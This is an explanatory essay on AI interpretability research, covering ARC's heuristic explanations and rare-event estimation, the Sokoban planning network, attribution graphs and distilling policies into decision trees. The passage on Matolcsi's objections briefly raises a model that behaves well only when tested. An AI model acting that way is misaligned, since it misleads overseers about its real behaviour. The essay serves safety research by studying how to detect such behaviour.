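A proof about a network must allow for every way its parts might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. It has to assume the worst about each one, which weakens its guarantee. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton described an alternative called a heuristic explanation, which gives a best guess by assuming there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. The guess changes if someone later points out more structure. ARC applied this to one of the small transformers from Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs. Its explanation approximates the errors that a proof would have to bound, and the resulting estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven guarantees are.

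But a guess that may change needs some measure of how good it is. Hilton's measure, surprise accounting, adds two quantities in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

The surprise of the explanation counts how many things in it just happened to work out. The remaining surprise depends on how likely the behaviour would be by chance, given only the explanation.

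Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which always outputs TRUE. Without any explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs has an even chance of giving FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and leaves $256 \log_2(1/0.75)$ bits of surprise, for a total of about 107.25. The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern, but adding it lowers the total only to 107.17. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. With this pattern included as well, the explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because it shows that the bottom half is the negation of the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE.

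Surprise accounting also shows when to stop looking for a better explanation. Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying it in negated form, so he knew there was no further pattern to find. In general, an explanation is complete if its total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If a network has memorised arbitrary facts and no explanation has a lower total than a table of those facts, the table is good enough. ARC's position is therefore compatible with the counting argument about random policies, because it implies only that some explanation is about as long as the network, not that a much shorter one exists.

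### Doing as well as random tests

The simplest way to estimate how often an agent enters the red zone is to run it on random inputs and count, but this works badly for rare events. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a program checks a network's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds independently for one input in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Random testing would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to estimate this. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million inputs and multiply them.

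Three million inputs are too few for reliable estimates, because a million random inputs contain one case of a given condition on average, and none 37% of the time. A hundred million inputs per condition would give decent estimates, and the total would still be billions of times smaller than $10^{18}$. Wrongly assuming that the conditions are independent would cause a much larger error. If the same inputs trigger all three conditions, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

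ARC's general claim, the matching sampling principle, is more modest. It says that with the right explanation, a program can do at least as well as random tests, whatever the network. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be a number that a network with parameters $\theta$ outputs, where $c$ selects a question and $x$ is random. For an agent, $c$ might be the layout of a maze and $x$ the starting square, with an output of 1 if the agent enters the red zone. According to the principle, every architecture $M$ has an estimator $G$, and every $\theta$ has an explanation $w$ of length at most $O(|\theta|)$, a constant times the length of $\theta$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, three things then hold:

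- $G$ takes no more time than running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, up to a constant factor;
- averaged over random questions, its squared error is no larger than the error of that many random tests,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(\theta, w, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big];$$

- $G$ is mechanistic.

The same explanation must serve for all the questions. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

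Random testing already meets the time limit and, on average, the error limit, without any explanation. The principle goes further only by requiring the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't defined. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator works out the average from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ inputs, a rough analysis gives an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Random testing would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^{20}$, about 0.0001, because nothing in the analysis connects those hundred inputs with the rest. ARC thinks its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to work with the principle, but without a definition nobody can prove it in general or refute it.

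The argument again relies on the no-coincidence idea. Suppose a rough analysis of a circuit with 100 input bits predicts that it outputs TRUE half the time, but the real figure is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 random tests would reveal. If the difference is too large to be chance, it has a cause, which an explanation can point to. Perhaps some parts of the circuit share an input. For example, the circuit $(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ and } x_3)$ outputs TRUE for one input in eight, but anyone who overlooks that $x_2$ occurs twice will calculate one in sixteen. Or perhaps only ten of the 100 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output TRUE on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to name the ten bits, and the estimator can run through the combinations.

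In the ten-bit example, an estimator with time to check only 512 combinations would do slightly better than 512 random tests, so ARC claims only that an estimator can match random testing in general. ARC expects a much larger advantage for trained networks because they have more structure. It limits the explanation to about the length of $\theta$ because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more structure than could fit in it.

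### Explanations that depend on the training

The principle is only that an explanation exists. ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which every training algorithm has a matching algorithm that produces the explanation in about the same time as the training takes. The estimator uses the explanation without checking it, and the guarantee holds on average over random training runs.

ARC has good reason to follow a network's training, because the explanation could be impossible to find by studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient reader can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. Someone could scramble a network's weights in this way. One of ARC's researchers therefore argues, in an overview of the agenda (2026), that it is necessary to record structure as it enters the weights during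 training. This is no longer possible for a network whose developer released only the weights.

The overview also considers AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. Its training code and random seed describe the network briefly and exactly, but they take too long to run. The explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. ARC's researcher describes this part of the agenda as half-baked.

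### What ARC has achieved by 2026

ARC's strongest result is for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of a layered network with random weights without running it on any inputs. The inputs follow a normal distribution, so their means and variances are known. The algorithm uses these to approximate the means, variances and correlations of the units in the first hidden layer, along with some correlations among three or more units. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output.

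For networks of fixed depth with $n$ units per layer, ARC proved that the algorithm needs time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, whereas random testing needs $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for a similar error. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate, to within 30%, some probabilities a hundred times smaller than random testing can detect with a similar amount of computation. However, it often took longer to run, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize it for the hardware. It also scales worse with depth than random testing does, and ARC has no comparable result for networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

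The same approach, which alternates exact steps with simplifications, also works for some purely mathematical quantities. *Competing with sampling* reports an algorithm for estimating the chance that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of every vector in a random collection. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the method to a wider class of quantities, including the permanent of a random matrix, which is a sum of products of the matrix's entries.

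None of these results tests the claim about the length of explanations. A random network has no special structure, so its explanation is empty. In a trained network, correlations among many units at once can become important, and the algorithm leaves most of them out. ARC suspects that an explanation could list the important ones, but has not shown how to produce such a list.

Trained networks have proved much harder to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. In the task ARC has studied longest, a network reads a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. The smallest network ARC analysed in detail has ten parameters, reads two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. It chooses by comparing two output scores, and the difference between them is a linear function of the two numbers within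 each of six regions. The choice is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, the coefficients of the two numbers should be equal but differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, so the network chooses wrongly in a thin wedge of inputs. The size of the wedge gives the error rate. By surprise accounting, the explanation takes about 40 bits, compared with 160 bits for ten weights of sixteen bits each.

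A network with 32 parameters reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially as sequences get longer, so ARC had to use approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking each region. Its estimates are about as efficient as random testing. ARC's researchers think they more or less understand the network.

ARC's researchers have failed to fully explain a network of 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Most of the others have too many connections for this kind of analysis. The researchers used what they had learned to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but most of the trained network's units don't correspond to anything in it. They would consider it a major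 breakthrough to match random testing on the trained network. Even the example network for the maze has over eleven times as many parameters as this 432-parameter network.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network. He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His optimism draws on the history of mathematics, in which people found and explained thousands of surprising phenomena by hand. That record may overstate how often such phenomena can be explained, because mathematicians tend to work on problems they have some hope of solving. There is no such record yet for large networks. If someone generates random mathematics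 problems for GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, the only way to predict how many it will solve is to run it and count.

### Facts that come from outside the network

ARC recommends reading a set of objections by David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025. His greatest worry is that some regularities have no reason inside the network. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason lies in American political history, which nobody can find in the weights. The weights reflect only that the two words often occurred together in the training text.

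But if an explanation may take some facts as given, we need a rule for which ones. "The model behaves well whenever a test requires it to" is also a regularity. An explanation that took it as given would not distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only in tests.

ARC's plan at the time was to limit the computing time for the search and to score explanations by how much of what matters they cover. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could devise such a score. Suppose a network relies on the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but contains no theory that connects them. An explanation that derives both from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately. But a search that rewards such connections might use up its time rediscovering Newton's physics, which the network never used, before it reaches anything dangerous. Tools also make the problem harder,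 because if an agent runs code or looks things up on the internet, its success depends partly on things that no analysis of its weights can reveal.

Matolcsi also questions the no-coincidence idea. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square table of that size, filled with 1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. He and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. If the no-coincidence idea is right, either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it to be true. The basic terms were also uncertain, and Matolcsi recalls in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that outsiders soon asked him what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and he couldn't answer.

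A researcher who had returned to ARC replied to the objections in 2026. ARC no longer takes any fact about a pure computation as given. For example, a chess program wins less often after losing its queen. Against a known opponent, this follows from the rules and how the two sides choose their moves. An explanation should predict the size of the effect more accurately than playing out the games would.

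An explanation may start only from facts about data from the outside world, and these should be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple enough, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so it has to be derived from simpler facts.

ARC now hopes for a single explanation of the whole network that would help answer typical questions about it, and no longer thinks that the search has to choose what to explain. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have roughly a trillion parameters. A question so specific that it takes $n$ bits to pick out may need another $n$ bits of explanation. The explanation leaves out details without a pattern, which the estimator handles by using more computing time.

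This answer is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, but it makes the task larger, as the reply concedes. An explanation must now account for all the structure in a network, including parts irrelevant to safety. ARC has also done little concrete work on data from the outside world, according to its researcher's overview.

Training a policy in a simulator avoids the problem of outside data. The simulator is itself a program, so how often the agent enters the red zone is determined entirely by computation. If ARC is right, that frequency has an explanation about the same size as the policy. ARC has not published such an explanation for any trained policy. Its proofs about networks cover only random ones, and the largest trained network that it more or less understands has 32 parameters and is not an agent.

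## The case for reading the algorithm from the network

ARC is looking for explanations that a program can use, while many other researchers in mechanistic interpretability want explanations that a person can read. These researchers think training often leaves an algorithm in a network's weights, and that people can recover it and state it briefly. An algorithm can be a very short explanation because it repeats the same few steps on every input. A multiplication table for all pairs of four-digit numbers has 81 million entries, but the rules of long multiplication fit on a page.

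The most detailed example is an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its network has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly 40,000 times as many as the largest trained network that ARC more or less understands. However, the researchers who study the Sokoban network accept a looser kind of understanding.

Two earlier studies of game-playing networks had recovered parts of the procedure by which a network chooses a move, but not all of it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) found eleven groups of units that track the goal's position in a maze, and partly steered the agent by changing them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) used the network's internal values to predict the best move two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line.

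### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets on a grid with walls. When it moves into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction unless something blocks it. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner can't be moved again, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Four boxes and an agent can be arranged on an open 8 by 8 grid in 38 million ways, and the training set contains 900,000 levels. The general game is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that solves every level.

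Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this type of network in 2019. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. A layer updates the numbers at a square using information from that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the grid. All three layers run three times before each move. A final part, which contains about 0.8 million of the 1.3 million parameters, turns the result into a score for each action.

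The stored numbers carry over from one move to the next, so the agent may act differently on the same board depending on what it saw earlier. A complete explanation would have to cover what the agent saw earlier as well as the current board.

Two groups have studied such networks closely. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one that solves 97.3% of new levels of the kind used in training. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another that solves 99.3% of such levels, 76.6% of a medium set and 42.8% of a hard set.

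The training was model-free, meaning the network received neither a simulator of the game nor a search method. Yet the agent behaves as if it plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues' agent has to stand still for the first six steps, it solves 81.3% of the medium levels and 49.7% of the hard ones.

### Finding a plan with probes

Extra time could help an agent for reasons other than planning, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

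They guessed that the network stores its plan square by square, using two concepts. The first is whether a box will leave the square later in the episode and, if so, in which direction the agent will push the next one. The second is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which side. Because both concepts depend on what the agent does later, the researchers ran it for 3,000 episodes, labelled the squares afterwards, and trained linear probes to predict the labels.

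A linear probe is a simple classifier. For each of five labels (four directions and "never"), this one computes a weighted sum of the 32 numbers at one square, and it picks the label with the highest sum. It has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to work out the plan by itself.

The researchers scored the probes on 1,000 new episodes with the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect. A probe scores high on a label only if it finds most of the squares with that label and is usually right when it assigns the label. Averaged over the five labels, the probe for box pushes scored 0.93 in the second layer. A probe that received the visible contents of the square instead scored 0.25. Adding the eight neighbouring squares raised the score from visible contents to 0.52 but the score from the second layer only to 0.95, so the network stores nearly all of this information at the square it concerns. For the agent's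 own movements, the one-square probe scored 0.86, against 0.23 from the visible contents.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes with 10,240 weights, which read everything stored in a layer, predicted those actions only somewhat better than probes that read the board. This makes such a list unlikely, at least in a form a linear probe can find.

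With the square-by-square probes, the researchers could watch a plan change while the network was computing. In one level, the first plan is to push a box down into a corridor that leads to a nearby target. The box would then block the agent from reaching the side it has to push from next. A few passes later, the plan takes a longer route that works. In other levels, routes grow forward from the boxes, backward from the targets, or in several places at once, much as in parallel bidirectional search. If the agent has to wait five steps before it moves, the decoded plan gets closer to what the agent later does.

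Bush and colleagues inferred the resemblance to bidirectional search from examples, many in levels they designed to make plans easy to see. They call this part of their analysis qualitative.

### Changing the plan

A probe can also pick up information that the network stores but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the plan changes what the agent does. They built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally takes the short one. For each label $k$, a trained probe has a vector $w_k$ of 32 weights. The researchers added this vector to the stored numbers $g_{x,y}$ at a square:

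$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers added the vector for "never" on the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. The test succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

Changing the agent's own route this way worked in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Changing a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. So the agent uses these stored values when it chooses a route. The researchers made the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and mirroring 25 designs, so the sample is less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

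### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues moved from studying what the network stores to studying how its weights compute it. They found that probes are mostly unnecessary. A channel is one of the 32 stored numbers taken across the whole grid, with one value per square. The network has 96 channels, and 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, contain parts of planned routes. In a path channel for "right", for example, a strong value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

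Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold moves ten to fifty steps away. This lets the network plan two pushes in different directions from the same square. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, and then moves to a short-term channel.

To build a route, the network uses kernels, which are 3-by-3 tables of weights. A kernel $W$ turns a channel $h$ into new values by

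$$(W * h)(x, y) = \sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{j=-1}^{1} W_{ij}\, h(x+i,\, y+j).$$

If $W_{-1,0}$ is the only large weight, each square's new value is a multiple of the old value of the square on its left. A route in the "right" channel then grows by one square to the right every time the network applies the kernel.

Suppose a box is in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 6. The agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In an idealised version of the account, kernels that respond to the visible board first put a positive value in the "right" channel at column 2, where the box is, and at column 5, next to the target. One extension kernel then copies the column 2 value forward to column 3, and another copies the column 5 value back to column 4, which completes the route.

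Other kernels let a route turn by copying a value from one direction's channel into another's. Their weights are smaller, so routes mostly continue straight until something stops them. Negative values at walls and targets keep a route from growing.

The same kernels remove dead ends from the plan by carrying negative values back along a route. In one 20-by-20 level, the route that grows backward from the target goes straight up at a fork, turns right at a wall and runs into a second wall. A negative value spreads from there towards the fork and weakens the choice to go up. The route then grows along the other branch and meets the part that started at the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the value at the second wall positive, the plan seemed to run through the wall.

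They repeated this test on 512 levels, at places where part of a route faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive preserved that part of the route in 85% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 49% for the short-term ones. The researchers think that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as choosing between routes. If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions weaken each other at the same square until one dominates.

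Finally, the network copies the box's route into channels for the agent, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. Four more channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and another four spread it over the whole grid for the final part of the network to read.

Two kinds of experiment support these labels. In the first, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute the channels from the current board. This reduced the number of medium levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

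In the second, the researchers tried to change 10,000 of the agent's moves by changing channels. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels, slightly more often than with probes for box movement (82.5%). With the agent channels it worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. With the channels that feed the final part it worked 99.7% of the time, which isn't surprising because they already contain the next move.

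### A level of 40 by 40 squares

The network trained on grids of 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls. It can't run on larger grids because its final part only works at that size. To run it on larger levels, the researchers replaced this part with a probe of 135 parameters and left the rest of the network unchanged. The probe had predicted the original part's action 77.9% of the time.

In this form, it solves the level with the fork at 20 by 20 squares but fails at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. It fails because the values in the path channels weaken as a route grows, and after 10 to 15 squares they are too weak to extend the route further.

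If that is the cause, stronger kernels should help. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the stored values by 1.2, and the network solved the level at 40 by 40. In zigzag levels, the largest size it could solve rose from 15 to 25 squares a side. (The main text gives the factor for the large level as 1.4. The appendix gives 1.2, and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

This supports the account, since it identified the cause of a failure and suggested a repair that worked. But the researchers tested the repair on a few levels they built by hand. They also tried strengthening only the kernels of the path channels, which worked less well. The account doesn't obviously explain why, because those kernels should matter most.

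Another test concerns the agent's apparent preference for short routes. According to the account, the network does not measure length, and it usually chooses short routes only because they connect sooner. The researchers loaded its memory with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Someone who assumed that the agent prefers short routes would have predicted the first choice incorrectly.

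### How much of the behaviour the account predicts

Taufeeque and colleagues don't report how often one could predict the agent's next move from their account alone. They never write the algorithm out as a separate program and compare its moves with the network's. They also don't turn the account into a proof, as Gross and colleagues did for small transformers. They describe their work as partial reverse-engineering.

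They also report that a linear formula predicts the values in the box channels with a correlation of 66% when given the current board and the agent's future moves, and 21% when given the current board alone. With the labels, a reader can therefore interpret a stored value once the network has computed it, but may still have to run the network to find out which route it will choose on a difficult level.

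The researchers also can't explain some of the agent's behavior. It sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to another box and then returns to the first, and they don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and some of their other descriptions are tentative (e.g. "longer-term down moves?").

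The researchers see a clean pattern that extends a route when they average many kernels together. When they look at the individual kernels for one direction, they find the pattern in many of them but not in most. To simplify the analysis, they also ignore part of what the network carries over between moves, although replacing that part with its average reduces performance by 21%.

A complete explanation would also have to predict the agent's mistakes, and the agent fails more than half of the hard levels. The fading values explain its failures on oversized grids, but a reader can't use them to predict which normal-sized hard levels it will fail.

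The account is short partly because it leaves things out. To predict every move, it would have to include how strong the competing values are, since small differences decide between similar routes. Nobody knows how much shorter that version would be than the roughly 500,000 weights outside the final part. The incomplete account is still useful because it makes a reader much better at predicting what will happen if someone changes the network.

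### Other networks, and other readers

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. Bush and colleagues found the same two concepts in a network with one layer that runs nine times per move, in one with nine layers that runs once, and in a 24-block network with no memory. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes for the agent's movements to newer Sokoban agents. A four-layer agent had a more complete plan at first, but a two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. These results make it less likely that the plans are peculiar to one network. Nearly all the evidence still comes from one game, though, and for the weight-level account it also comes from one type of network.

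It is also unclear how much expertise it takes to recover such an algorithm. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans and how these guide its behaviour. The team had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided the main findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts, and the team's reports contained 8.33 of them on average. The team did best at finding information with probes and worse at interventions, and it missed that the network plans from both ends.

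Other AI research systems recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings. The team's language models may have seen the 2025 study during training, but the other systems used some of the same models, so memory alone was probably not enough to recover the findings. Even with the right question, the algorithm was harder to find than the information it works on.

### Networks that hold many separate rules

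The Sokoban explanation is short because the network extends every route in much the same way. Another network could contain thousands of rules of thumb, each of which applies to a few inputs. Even if researchers understood every rule, a full explanation would be long because it would have to cover each one.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) reports something like this in language models that do arithmetic. Most of the models' accuracy came from a small share of their units, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and makes the answers that go with it more likely. For 47 + 38, for example, one unit might boost answers between 80 and 90, and another might boost answers that end in 5. Together they produce 85, though neither has added the numbers. The models had apparently learned neither the method taught in school nor a table of all the answers.

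A network can also combine an algorithm with rules of thumb. The Sokoban network extends routes systematically but chooses between them using less orderly preferences, which account for some of the behaviour that Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain. There is no obvious way to know how much of a network is algorithm and how much is rules of thumb before analysing it in detail.

### Language models, one prompt at a time

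Researchers usually explain large language models one response at a time. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of a model with a stand-in whose units, called features, are easier to interpret, then traced which features contributed to the output on a particular prompt. In one example, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and features for possible rhyme words became active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to end the line differently.

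Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that each graph is valid only for its own prompt, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input. This is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that a description of the weights is right for every input. For example, the kernels are the same on small and large grids, but they fail to complete the route on the large one.

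In language models, too, a probe can predict an output without showing that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if a stored feature influences the planned word and the model also prepares a context that leads up to it. The paper re-examines a study whose probes could predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence. Changing the stored values did not seem to have the required effect on the animal, and the model may not have needed to prepare for it. The paper therefore concludes that planning is unlikely in this case.

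## The case for replacing the network with a simpler policy

Researchers studying the Sokoban network try to describe it while keeping it as the agent's policy. Distillation instead trains a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network and then replaces the network with it. Because the tree is now the agent's policy, it is a complete and exact explanation of what the agent does, and nobody has to prove that it matches the original network. The explanation is also short if a small tree can do the task well.

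Replacing a network with a simpler policy makes most sense if the network's size matters more for learning a task than for performing it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) builds on earlier research suggesting that deep networks outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If that is right, developers could use a large network to find a good policy and a small program to carry it out.

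### Fitting a tree to a network's actions

Distillation begins by running the network in its environment and recording every state with the action the network takes. A standard algorithm then fits a decision tree to these records. It finds the feature and threshold that best separate the actions, splits the records there, and repeats the process on each part.

The records contain only states that the network visits. If the network keeps a car in the middle of the road, for example, they have no examples of a car on the verge. When the tree makes a small mistake and the car drifts onto the verge, nothing in the tree's training determines a sensible action there, so it will probably make another mistake. In a run of 100 steps, a tree that has a 1% chance of an error at each step and never recovers from one spends about 37 steps off course on average, compared with one step if it could recover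 immediately.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced an algorithm called DAgger that deals with this. After the first round, the tree drives. For every state the tree reaches, the algorithm records what the network would have done there, then it fits a new tree to all the records so far and repeats the process. If a tree drifts onto the verge, the next tree is therefore trained on examples of how to get back. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that this loop produced better policies than a single round of copying, on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

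### Which mistakes matter

DAgger counts every disagreement with the network as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor. Suppose it has 101 squares and the agent starts in the middle. The best policy walks left and, one square before the end, steps down through a door for a reward of 153. The right end has a slightly smaller reward, and the left end has none. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best policy in 50 of the 51 squares it visits, a fidelity of 98%, but it misses the door and earns nothing. Always walking right earns almost the full reward, even though it matches the best policy in only one of the 51 squares visited.

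Bastani and colleagues therefore measure a mistake by what it costs:

$$\ell(s, \pi) = V(s) - Q(s, \pi(s)).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the network would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it first took action $a$. Walking right from the middle of the corridor loses no reward by this measure, because the network could still turn round and reach the door.

Their algorithm, VIPER, adds a simplified version of this measure to DAgger. It weights each state by the most reward that any action there could lose, $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, so that states where a mistake could lose a lot of reward appear more often in the training data. The simplification makes the measure less useful in the corridor. Stepping down where there is no door ends the run, so every square except the two ends has an action that loses the whole reward. All those squares would get the same weight,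 and VIPER would still select the policy that misses the door.

In practice the weights made the trees much smaller. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score in the video game Pong had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. For a toy version of Pong, 31 nodes were enough. For cart-pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, three nodes were enough, one for a test and two for actions. But VIPER's trees don't give the best possible trade-off between size and performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

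The tree's 769 nodes also cover only part of what the network does. The original Pong network reads the pixels on the screen, while the tree starts from a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. Another program has to compute these numbers from the image, and a complete explanation of an agent that plays from the screen would have to include that program.

Small trees are also easier to verify. For five states in Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how much the state could change before the tree chose a different action, which took less than three seconds per state. They also ran a verifier on a network trained on the same features. The verifier took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

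Developers who replace the network can also choose a policy with properties they can prove. In one version of cart-pole, the network and the tree fitted to it both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, so the pole might never settle upright. Bastani and colleagues fitted another tree, with three nodes and a linear formula at each leaf, to a classical controller designed for stability. In under four seconds, they proved for a close approximation of the physics that this tree brings the pole to rest after any small enough disturbance.

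### Measuring how simple a policy is

Trees, formulas and small networks have no obvious common measure of length. Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into about 40,000 linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees (which test weighted sums of features rather than single features) and small networks. To measure interpretability, they translated each policy into plain Python with every operation written out. They used the time the program takes to compute an action as a proxy for the work a person would need to do the same, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy.

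The translation turned out to be necessary, because large and small policies of the same kind came out almost equally interpretable when measured in their original software.

One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar, in which a weak engine can't drive a car straight out of a valley, so the car has to rock back and forth. With $x$ for the car's position and $v$ for its velocity, the program computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

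$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{no push:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, the policy pushes left if the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009. Otherwise it pushes right, unless the car is close to its top speed. A reader can therefore work out from nine numbers and some arithmetic that the policy roughly pushes the car the way it is already going.

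Size and running time, the two stand-ins for readability, can rank policies differently. A tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests, each with a feature and a threshold, and an action at each leaf, so writing it down takes about 3,070 entries. For a task with eight features and four actions, a network with two hidden layers of 16 units has 484 parameters. But if the tree is balanced, finding an action takes ten comparisons, while the network needs 448 multiplications. Kohler and colleagues also found that trees did better on running time, but small networks could do better on size. A tree with a thousand leaves therefore isn't necessarily more readable than a small network, and a person would struggle to read either.

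The distilled policies almost always matched the original networks' reward on simple control tasks, but on average they earned less on simulated robots and Atari games. The kind of policy that best balanced simplicity and reward varied by task. It was a small network in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and a tree in Pong. The number of state features was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 features in the version tested, but none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, which has 180.

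Kohler and colleagues also measured how long it takes to verify claims about the policies, such as that the lander never pushes towards the ground when it is close to it. The time rose exponentially as the networks became less interpretable by their two measures. They timed only networks, because trees need different verification software and they argue that differences between the programs would make the comparison meaningless. The same objection applies to the Pong timings of Bastani and colleagues, although the software alone probably can't explain a gap between three seconds and more than an hour.

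### Cutting trees down

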